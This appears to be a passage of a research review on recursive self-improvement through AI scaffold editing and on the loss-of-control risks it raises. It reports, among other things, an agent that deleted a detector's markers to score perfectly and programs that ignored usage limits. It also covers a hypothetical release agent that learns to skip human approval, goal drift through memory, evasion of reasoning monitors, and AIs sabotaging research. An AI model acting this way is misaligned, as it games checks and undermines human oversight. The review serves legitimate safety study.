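where ΔC is the proportional increase in tokens, ΔS is the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ set how much extra cost to accept. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 5, for example, a gain of 0.02 justifies up to 20% more tokens.

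In the main comparison, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the search used 120 legal tasks. Xia and colleagues then tested the finished scaffolds on 40 other tasks from the same legal benchmark and on three different benchmarks of office and professional work.

| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Average on three other benchmarks | Million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
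| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| After a search without the restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| After RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Without the restrictions, the agent gained 3.4 points on the tasks used in the search but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks, while using more than twice as many tokens. RRSI gained less on the search tasks but more on the other benchmarks, up to 4.7 points on JobBench. The new scaffold also used 55% more tokens than the original, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

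Even with the restrictions, gains can be much smaller on new tasks. RRSI's largest gain was 14.1 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the Terminal-Bench tasks used in the search. The same scaffold raised that model's score on SWE-bench Verified by only 2.2 points. The model also had less room to improve there, since it started at 76.8% versus 64.6% on Terminal-Bench.

A real gain may not be worth the tokens it takes. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that agents used both on their tasks and on improving themselves. They gave each agent a stream of tasks and scored its work on each task before it could learn from that task. An agent that only kept notes of limited length matched or beat Meta-Harness, RRSI and another method, EvoSkill, while using 66% to 71% fewer tokens in total. Those three methods used at least three quarters of their improvement tokens to check proposed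 changes.

Gains may also run out because of the kinds of edits agents make. Hebbar and colleagues observe that scaffold edits mostly fix parsing, retries and tool handling, and rarely add subject-matter reasoning that the model could not already produce. Once an agent can read its own outputs correctly, improving the parser further helps little. This fits the agents in *Hyperagents* that started at zero because their answers were badly formatted. It fits the LawBench classifier less well, because that classifier learned something about the cases themselves.

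### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

*SIA* tests what happens when training continues after scaffold edits have stalled. Its supervising agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, can both edit the scaffold and train gpt-oss-120b. The training uses reinforcement learning and a small set of added weights. In all three experiments, the supervisor edited the scaffold first and switched to training when progress slowed.

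| Task | Start | Best with scaffold edits | Best with scaffold edits and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing fast code for a graphics chip (speed relative to start) | 1 | 1.14 | 14.02 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (quality, maximum 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The difference is largest for the graphics chip code, which performs a calculation used in predicting protein structures. Scaffold edits gave the agent clearer compiler errors and more reliable timings, but made the code only 14% faster. Training then taught the model ways to arrange memory and calculations on that chip, and reduced the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds.

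Hebbar and colleagues take these results as evidence that training adds knowledge that no scaffold edit can provide, but the gene-activity task makes that doubtful. After training, the model added two lines of code that remove negative values and round the results to whole numbers, as real counts require. The earlier search had never produced these lines, but a scaffold edit could have added them. So the search had stopped improving before it reached the frozen model's limit, and training may have been a better way to find the improvement.

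The combined method also received extra computation after the scaffold search had ended. A fairer test would give another scaffold search the same amount. On the legal task, training rewarded the model for programs that the system ran on the test cases, so the 70.1% is not a clean measure of accuracy on new cases. The gain on the graphics chip is large enough that training probably helped there, but the experiment doesn't show how much a better scaffold search could have achieved.

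Combining the two methods can also increase the risk that the system exploits the evaluator. Hebbar and colleagues point out that the scaffold and the weights adapt to the same fixed test and to each other. The combined system may score well on that test but fail if either part changes.

### From better scaffolds to new models

A scaffold can also affect the weights of later models, because developers can train those models on records of successful work that the scaffold helped an agent produce. If a better scaffold leads to better records, a later model may no longer need the scaffold for some tasks that the earlier model could do only with it.

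*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu et al., 2026) addresses the first half of this process. Its scaffold is a written plan that assigns roles to several agents, gives them instructions, and specifies what information they pass on and when. The agents complete a task under the current plan. A model then compares the result with the one from the previous plan, and another model uses the history of these comparisons to revise the plan. Each revision requires only one new attempt and one comparison, so the search uses little compute.

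The team tested the method on 30 invented machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. After a few revisions of the plan, agents at a high reasoning setting won more comparisons than the same models at higher reasoning settings. With Claude Opus 4.8, the revised plan cost up to 60% less than the most intensive setting. The agents did not produce much more text, so the improvement seems to come from passing each other more relevant information.

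Language models judged the results both during the revisions and in the final comparison, so some of the wins may reflect the judges' preferences. The results support the claim that a scaffold can improve a frozen model's work, but Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the improved records to test whether they would produce a better successor.

A more direct method is to improve the scaffold of an agent whose task is to train models. *RSI-Opt* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 5.5. The new scaffold raised the agent's summary score from 10.48 to 14.33 on the tasks used in the search, but the score fell slightly on six new tasks, from 5.22 to 4.87. The same scaffold improved two other models' scores on the new tasks, from −0.36 to 3.11 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.80 to 4.30 for a third model.

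Opus 5.5 may already have used good procedures on the new tasks, while the other two models benefited from having them written down. In any case, the strongest agent did not become better at training models in general. For gains to compound this way, the new scaffold would have to help produce a better model, which would then have to find a still better scaffold, and *RSI-Opt* tested only part of that sequence.

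### How much do agents speed up AI research?

Agents can help produce new models without carrying out the whole process. If they write code, run experiments and analyse results faster, human researchers can develop the next model sooner. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the preview of its coding agent in February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much faster research has become, because people may still decide what to build and which results matter.

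METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the speed-up more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to internal company information. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the work, reviewed data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

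Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

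METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase, AI assistance adds about 0.7 times the old rate.

Anthropic was more cautious in its own public estimate in August, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Outsiders can't fully check these figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

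People's estimates of their own productivity also suggest a large change. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects these answers are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

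None of these estimates measures the contribution of scaffolding, though it may well account for a substantial part of the speed-up. METR's 80% refers to AI assistance as a whole, and researchers received better models as well as better scaffolds during this period. Models and scaffolds also depend on each other, since a model can't run an experiment without a scaffold. One way to separate their effects would be to give similar research teams each combination of an old or new model with an old or new scaffold. That still wouldn't isolate the effect of self-modification, because people designed much of the scaffolding in use.

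Measures of the model alone can't supply the missing figure either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This number isn't changed by a better scaffold or by the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. If an agent improves while its model's loss stays the same, the gain could come from either.

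Observers also disagree about how far the current trend will continue. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of data is weak support for that forecast, especially when the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Research may slow down where results take longer to judge.

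### Does retraining slow the loop?

An agent can use a new scaffold immediately, whereas a new model first needs a training run that may take months. Forethought, a research organisation, examined how much retraining would slow progress once AI could do all AI research. Its rough note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concludes that retraining would delay the acceleration of progress but probably not prevent it.

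The argument measures progress in doublings of software efficiency, each of which halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model. Forethought estimates, with wide uncertainty, that efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. The developer can use one more doubling to shorten the training run instead of making the model more capable. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

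Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of software, with retraining it takes two doublings. The argument also assumes that developers can split the work across enough chips to shorten training, which may not always be possible.

Forethought's numerical model gives a longer delay. The model starts when AI has just automated AI research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before AI capabilities become infinite in the model. No real system could reach infinite capabilities, so the useful comparison is between the columns.

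| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining (months) | First training run takes 30 days (months) | First training run takes 100 days (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the numerical model, retraining makes the process about two to three and a half times as long. The simpler argument makes it only 20% longer because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the numerical model assumes that automation arrives when the runs are still long. The numerical model also uses half of the available computation for retraining, so the delay comes from slower research as well as from waiting for a new model.

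Forethought applies the version without retraining to improvements such as better prompts and tools. These could keep progress going while a new model trains, and could allow faster acceleration than the version with retraining predicts. But the version without retraining assumes such improvements can continue indefinitely. If M2 is right and the ceiling is low, scaffold gains will stop until a new model raises it. If agents can train specialised models as part of their scaffolds, as in *SIA*, the ceiling may be high enough for the gains to continue much longer.

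The benefit also depends on how much of the old scaffold remains useful with the new model. A successor from the same developer might lose less than Gemini did with other models' scaffolds in *HarnessDev*, but some of the search may still need repeating after each training run.

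## Which loss-of-control scenarios does this route avoid?

An agent that edits only its scaffold never trains a new model. Many loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI, begin with a new model, so growth through scaffolding alone should avoid some of them. How many depends on what each scenario requires.

### The case for agents that work in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, make a detailed optimistic argument about language agents, which they define as language models whose scaffold stores goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. For example, an agent in Smallville, a simulated town of such agents, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading the neighbours. Anyone could have opened its memory file and read the plan.

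They contrast this with agents that learn their goals from a numerical reward, which can fail to capture what its designers meant. In one experiment, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward measured the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. Agents that learned to open chests when keys were scarce kept hoarding keys even when they had more keys than chests. A language agent doesn't need such a reward, because people can tell it to open the chests, and its model already encodes the fact that spare keys are useless.

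Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to a 2021 estimate by Carlsmith. It concerns artificial general intelligence, which they describe as AI that can make and pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. If people build it, the estimate puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at about 10%, the product of four probabilities. They recalculate it twice:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
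|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The last two columns differ by a factor of almost 40 only because they use different numbers for the phrases "very substantial" and "moderate". The table shows where the argument applies, but it doesn't measure risk.

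The argument also assumes that people write the agent's goals. If an agent can edit the file that holds its goals, it may act on goals that no person chose.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly argues that, at a given level of ability, a system is safer if more of that ability comes from scaffolding and less from a larger model. The agent works in steps that a person can understand and would approve, and people have more places to intervene. A smaller model is also less likely to have learned to deceive its trainers.

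This comparison holds capability fixed, but an agent that rewrites its scaffold becomes more capable. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer the agent to an equally capable system built on a larger model, but it doesn't imply that the agent is as safe as before the rewrite.

Christiano also links the lower risk of deception to interfaces designed by people rather than produced by optimisation. In a self-modifying scaffold, a search keeps whichever interface scores best, so part of this advantage disappears. He thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. But the Darwin Gödel Machine had already produced objective hacking in 2025, with models much weaker than today's.

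### A successor with different goals

In this scenario, an AI builds a more capable AI, or retrains itself into one, and the new system pursues different goals. This can happen because training shapes goals in ways that nobody fully controls. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives the example of a machine that learns to make paper clips. It earns its rewards by bending metal, so it comes to value bending. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor finds that casting is faster and comes to value casting. Both make paper clips, but each now has a reason to keep metal away from the other.

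Scaffold-only growth doesn't train the model, so the weights can't pick up a new goal through training. However, unchanged weights don't guarantee that the system's goals stay the same.

Suppose an agent prepares software releases, and its prompt requires a human reviewer to approve each one. The reviewer doesn't reply and the deadline is close, so the agent publishes a release without approval. The evaluator scores releases on whether they work and arrive on time. This one does both, so it gets full marks, and the improver saves the lesson "skip approval when the reviewer is slow" in memory. Every later session loads that lesson. At first the agent might wait a day before skipping approval, but after further successes it might wait only ten minutes.

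The weights haven't changed, yet an agent that used to wait for approval no longer does. The probability that it takes action a on task x is

P(a | W, C, x),

where W is the weights and C the scaffold, including memory. Freezing W fixes how the model responds to any given text, but C is part of that text. If "goal" means a disposition of the weights, the goal is unchanged, because the agent would wait again if someone deleted the line. If it means what the agent is working towards, the agent now puts punctuality above approval. The second meaning matters more for control, since people have to deal with the whole agent.

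*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the two stages of this process procedural drift and goal drift. In procedural drift, an agent's methods get worse as it reinforces poor ways of working. In goal drift, biases that build up in memory shift the agent away from its original instructions. The lesson about slow reviewers starts as procedural drift, when it is only a shortcut, and becomes goal drift when it overrides an instruction.

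*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested something close to this in simulated stock trading. Agents had to maximise profit over 30 steps while other messages pressed them to do something else. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had other models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through, with the record of its drift in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been reliable on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Reasoning models resisted better, though how much better varied between model families.

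A harmful goal can also pass between sessions through memory. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first session, a prompt gave the agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it had no means of carrying out. In the second, an agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task could read the first agent's memory and had the means to carry out that goal.

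In one scenario, the first agent's prompt led it to treat a team's wiki as a security risk that it should delete. It had no tool for deleting files, so it left a note in memory. The next agent, whose task was to save some code changes, found the note and deleted the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

The later agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the prompt stated it outright, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent cared about. Goals persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work and passed from weaker models to stronger ones. No misaligned goal spread when the first prompt didn't contain one.

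The researchers planted the goals, so these percentages don't measure how often an agent would develop one by itself. They do show that an agent with no harmful goal of its own may act on one it finds in its notes. The agents in this experiment could write only to memory and files. An agent that can also edit its prompt and control code has more places to leave an instruction.

A changed memory is still easier to correct than a changed model, because someone who finds the line about slow reviewers can delete it. So scaffold-only growth keeps goals from changing through changes to the model, but they can still change through memory, and people can reverse that change if they notice it.

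An agent can also bring in other models, as SICA and the agent in *SIA* did. If an agent hands most of its work to a model with different weights, that model is a successor in practice, even though the original model's weights are still frozen.

### Would an AI hesitate to build its successor?

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the usual argument that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor, thinks most such AIs would have good reason not to, because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten the AI that made it, much as it would threaten people.

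He argues that what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align an improved system with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
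| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because each ability seems to require more than the one before. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. To improve itself, it must understand this and also do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than a capable system with the right goals. If alignment turned out to be the easiest of the three, people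 would probably solve it too, so the orders that begin with it are less alarming than they look.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. That would give people a chance to solve alignment before AI advances further.

The prediction assumes that improvement puts an AI's goals at risk. Salib acknowledges that this problem is clearest when the AI trains a new model or retrains itself, and he considers two ways around it. The AI could copy itself, but if its goal is to bend as much metal as possible without counting what its copies bend, each copy becomes a competitor. It could also run on faster hardware, which he calls relatively low-risk. However, that might require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, and a much faster mind might still end up with different priorities.

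Editing the scaffold has fewer of these drawbacks. It leaves the weights and any goals they encode unchanged, requires no factory, and lets the agent undo edits that turn out badly. A system that refused to train a successor would have much less reason to refuse a better search tool or a longer memory. Growth through the scaffold may therefore avoid the danger of a misaligned successor but remove a check on self-improvement.

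Editing its scaffold only partly frees a system from Salib's dilemma. As the release agent's lesson shows, a scaffold edit can change what an agent pursues, so a system that wanted to preserve its goals would still need to be careful. It could do this fairly easily, for example by keeping the file with its goals where the improver can't edit it. If the frozen weights limit how much scaffold changes can improve the system, it would eventually face the dilemma again, but with better tools for solving the alignment problem in its own favour.

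The brake may not exist in current systems. Agents in the experiments described earlier improved scaffolds when people told them to, and Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, the company that trains its successors. Salib's argument concerns systems that pursue their own goals and can act on them, so these examples don't refute it, but they do suggest that developers can't count on today's models to be reluctant.

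AIs' reluctance to create more capable systems would not necessarily be good for human control either. Salib suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop people from building such systems, for instance by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. That might prevent a dangerous successor, but people would already have lost a good deal of control if their AI systems were secretly sabotaging their research.

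### Could takeover come before self-improvement?

KvmanThinking (2025) took a similar argument further in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An AI that alters its own weights risks changing its goals, so it would have to understand its own values extremely well to improve safely. An AI clever enough for that might already be able to take over without improving itself.

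One commenter, Josh Snider, agreed about the order but didn't find it reassuring, because developers will have their models do the improving whether or not the models would choose to. He thought this had already begun, since earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT helped create later ones.

Another, faul_sname, replied with an argument about selection. If 99 out of 100 agents decline to build a successor that might not share their goals, the hundredth will build it. KvmanThinking objected that an agent with any goals at all would want its successor to share them. faul_sname then pointed to the agents people actually use. If someone asks one to speed up code for a graphics chip, it rearranges the calculations and tests the result. It is very unlikely to check whether the code will help train a rival.

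Zac Hatfield-Dodds questioned the assumption behind the exchange that systems able to improve themselves will have stable goals and try to preserve them. Charlie Steiner thought repeated self-modification would probably end in such a system but could start with something fairly incoherent, like a language model or a human. He later withdrew part of his technical argument but said Hatfield-Dodds's question still stood.

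The release agent fits this description. It has no fixed policy on approval, and one line of memory is enough to change what it does. It would be hard to rely on such a system to protect its goals, or to avoid improving itself because doing so might change them.

The debate began with an AI that alters its weights, but an AI that improves its scaffold's tools and memory may not have to solve the problem of preserving its values. If so, this kind of self-improvement could come well before any ability to take over, and could help bring about that ability. KvmanThinking's main point still holds, but for a different reason. A model already capable enough to escape control wouldn't need to improve its scaffold first, so limits on self-modification would not remove that danger.

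### A hidden training run and stolen weights

In some scenarios, a developer or an AI acting alone secretly trains a much more powerful model. The training run needs many chips for weeks or months, and someone has to hide the chips, the electricity use and the bill. An agent that improves only its scaffold doesn't need such a run, so these scenarios, as usually described, don't apply.

But the size of a training run also makes it easier to notice. The $22,000 spent on the full Darwin Gödel Machine run could go unnoticed in an ordinary software budget, and rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute would not cover it. The company that hosts the model can see the requests, but an agent improving its tools probably looks much like any other agent writing code. If the agent runs on an open model on private machines, no hosting company sees the requests at all. In this case,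 the route avoids the large training run that people were watching for, but the agent still becomes more capable.

Theft of the weights is a different problem, whether an outsider steals them or an AI copies itself to a computer its developer doesn't control. Das and colleagues rated the harm of the second scenario at nine out of ten, because a copy outside the network survives a shutdown.

An agent can improve its scaffold without access to its model's weights, by sending requests to a hosted model. If the agent copies only its scaffold to another computer, the host can therefore still stop it by closing its account. The agent could switch to an open model, but *HarnessDev* found that scaffolds often lose part of their benefit with a different model, and a weaker model would also limit what the agent could do.

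None of this protects the weights from theft, and improved scaffolds may make them more attractive to steal because a thief can get more out of them. The scaffold is also worth stealing, and it is far easier to copy than the weights because it consists of text and code. Someone who already has access to a capable model may gain a lot from a stolen scaffold, even one developed with a different model. The scaffold that evolved in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, also worked well with a newer model.

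Theft is partly a misuse problem, and the language-agent argument doesn't address misuse. The critic Yum argues that making AI systems easier to align also makes them more useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original paper's central claim covered only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI.

### A mind whose reasoning nobody can read

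A system is hard to supervise if people can't tell why it acts as it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that nobody can fully interpret a language model's weights, but they compare the model to a human brain. We can often explain what a person does from their beliefs and desires without knowing what their neurons are doing. A language agent writes down the equivalent of beliefs and desires, so people can explain its behaviour in the same way.

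Overseeing a system by reading its scaffold requires the words to mean roughly the same thing to the model as to a human reader, and they may not. For example, a reader can't tell why Promptbreeder's "SOLUTION" prompt worked. A search that keeps whatever scores best doesn't select for text that people understand. Ordinary language is also ambiguous. "Skip approval when the reviewer is slow" could refer to one reviewer on one evening or to every reviewer from now on.

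An agent may also start to use parts of its scaffold in ways nobody planned, such as storing working notes in a log meant for engineers. Keeping goals, memory and tools in separate files makes a scaffold easier to inspect, but it also makes it easier for an agent to find and change its own goals.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts also provides evidence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered an early finding that a hint in the question could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which then gave reasons that never mentioned the hint. They weren't very worried, partly because they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

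More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that its September model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning down. Anthropic raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative.

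Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring works only if five conditions hold:

- The model needs to write out its reasoning in order to do complex tasks.
- People can read what it writes.
- The text reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
- The monitor notices signs of harmful behaviour in the text.
- Reading the reasoning reveals more than watching the model's actions would.

GPT-6 Astra's ability to work without written reasoning weakens the first condition. News reports suggested that its design lets it do more of its thinking internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. None of the three developers reported on all five conditions, and most of the figures came from their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the models.

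Written reasoning remains valuable. OpenAI has said that its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the safety of language agents can't depend on the model continuing to think in words.

Freezing the weights helps a little, because it prevents further training from making the model's reasoning harder to read. Scaffold edits can still reduce how much of that reasoning people see. For example, an improver optimising for fewer tokens might add an instruction to answer directly. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise certain content in a model's reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. A scaffold search that rewarded versions for raising fewer alarms could plausibly have a similar effect through its choice of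 prompts and tools.

Code is more dependable evidence of what an agent's scaffold will do than the model's written reasoning. If a script publishes releases without approval, a reader can see that in the code, whatever reason the model gave for writing it, though the reader may not learn the agent's purpose. Scaffold-only growth therefore keeps the added parts open to inspection, while the model that writes and uses them may be getting harder to understand with each new generation.

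### A sudden jump in ability

If an AI becomes much more capable before people can react, people may rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system. Christiano thought that work on scaffolds could make this less likely. In 2023, developers were spending billions of dollars on larger models. He argued that if they spent only millions on agents, they would leave an "overhang" of many easy improvements that someone could later make all at once.

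His rough guess was that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, because fewer easy improvements would be left. He thought that estimates from 0 to 0.9 days were reasonable. He also guessed that an extra day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On those numbers, the half day gained later is worth as much as the full day lost now:

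0.5 × 2 = 1.

He thought a later day could be worth considerably more than that for policy work, which would make the exchange favourable.

This is an argument for people to find the improvements early and understand them. It applies less well to an agent that finds them on its own after a company has deployed it. The overhang still shrinks, but this may happen unobserved, within one system over a few days.

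GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that scaffolding can still produce large gains in ability, which a test of the bare model can miss. People built those scaffolds, so the results don't show how fast a model would make such gains on its own.

Frozen weights limit how much capability a system can gain by changing its scaffold, but not how quickly it can do so. Developers can copy a new tool or prompt from one open-source agent into another in minutes, so many systems could become more capable at about the same time. When a developer puts a new model into a scaffold that an older model spent months improving, the gains from both can arrive on the same day.

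### Hostile aims already in the weights

Training might already have given a model harmful aims that it doesn't reveal in tests. Freezing the weights doesn't remove these aims, and a better scaffold gives the model more opportunities to act on them by providing more memory, more tools and longer tasks.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine asking a future model, GPT-10, to organise a Valentine's Day party, and consider whether it might write a plan that secretly served its own ends. They find this unlikely for two reasons. The model wouldn't know that its answers were steering an agent, or how the agent worked. And because its weights don't change during use, it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

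The first reason fails for self-modifying scaffolds. A model that edits its own scaffold, as in *Hyperagents*, has to know how the scaffold works.

The second reason is stronger, but it covers less than it seems to. A model must store the details of a plan, such as which accounts it has opened or which step comes next, but it needn't store the aim if that is already in the weights. Every new session then begins with the aim, and separate copies may act in compatible ways without exchanging messages. Salib makes the related point that an AI might predict another's plans if the two are exact copies.

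The stored details help overseers only if someone reads them and recognises what they mean. A stored instruction to skip approval when a reviewer is slow looks the same whether it came from a hidden aim or an honest attempt to meet a deadline.

One advantage of frozen weights is that if researchers develop a reliable way to find hostile aims inside a model, they need to apply it only once. The result will stay valid however much the scaffold changes. Results from behavioural tests don't carry over in the same way, because a model that behaved well with a command line and no memory may never have had a chance to do serious harm, and its next scaffold may give it one.

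| Scenario | What it needs | Does scaffold-only growth remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A successor with different goals | Training that produces new goals | Removes this cause, unless the agent trains or calls other models; memory and prompts can still change what the agent pursues |
| A large hidden training run | Many chips running for weeks or months | Yes, but growth in ability also becomes harder to notice |
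| A mind whose reasoning nobody can read | Goals and plans that exist only inside the model | In part; people can inspect the scaffold, but the model's written reasoning may not show how it reaches its decisions |
| Theft of the weights | Access to the files that hold them | No; an agent can improve without them, but they remain worth stealing, and so does the scaffold |
| A sudden jump in ability | Gains that arrive faster than people respond | No; the ceiling limits the size of a jump but not its speed |
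| Hostile aims already in the weights | Harmful aims left by earlier training | No; the aims remain, and the agent gains more ways to act on them |

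## What has gone wrong when systems edited their own scaffolding?

Researchers have watched self-editing systems fail, usually in small experiments that they could stop, whereas the loss-of-control scenarios are mostly arguments about what could happen. The observed failures have four main causes: a score that doesn't measure what people want, a harmful lesson that the agent saves, access that the job doesn't require, and a disposition of the model. These causes need different remedies, since improving the score, for example, doesn't remove access that the agent should never have had.

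### Scores that rewarded the wrong change

The best-documented case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the system's agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault, to test whether self-modification could make agents more reliable.

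To detect invented calls automatically, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating an earlier tool call. Each version of the agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task it earned up to 1 point for avoiding invented calls and, if it had made none, up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 would give 1.67.

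Two versions stood out over 150 rounds. Version 96 scored 1.67 legitimately. The edits leading to it first improved the record of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a supposed tool result when no tool had run. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but without solving the problem. It had removed the markers the detector looked for in the log, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector stopped reporting invented calls.

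The problem was visible in the code but not in the score, which was the highest in the run. The system's archive lets people trace the edits behind each version, and the team was monitoring those edits. The edit behind version 114 replaces the markers with a new record format, which a code comment describes as a more structured way to keep the log. A hurried reviewer could have mistaken the change for routine cleanup and approved it.

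The team had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and found that objective hacking happened more often when the agent could read it. Even when the code is hidden, a search that tries enough edits can break a detector.

STOP had run into a similar problem in 2023. According to *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, the first scoring code for the bit puzzle assumed that programs would return their predictions in a particular arrangement. One edited improver returned them in a different arrangement, and the code gave it an obviously wrong accuracy of over 1000%.

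Another, less obvious failure in STOP involved the limits on how often a program could call the model and the scoring function, which the researchers did not strictly enforce at first. Most programs kept to the limits, but the few that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those. Revised improvers also often left out the written limits for the sake of "simplification", and at least one proposed program tried to set up its own access to the model with a larger allowance. Because selection favoured programs without the limits, the limits could have disappeared even if no program had been written to escape them.

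The same pressure affects prompts and notes. In a May 2026 experiment by Henry Pan, an agent wrote task-specific hints into its scaffold despite instructions not to. RRSI's check of proposed edits is meant to catch such hints.

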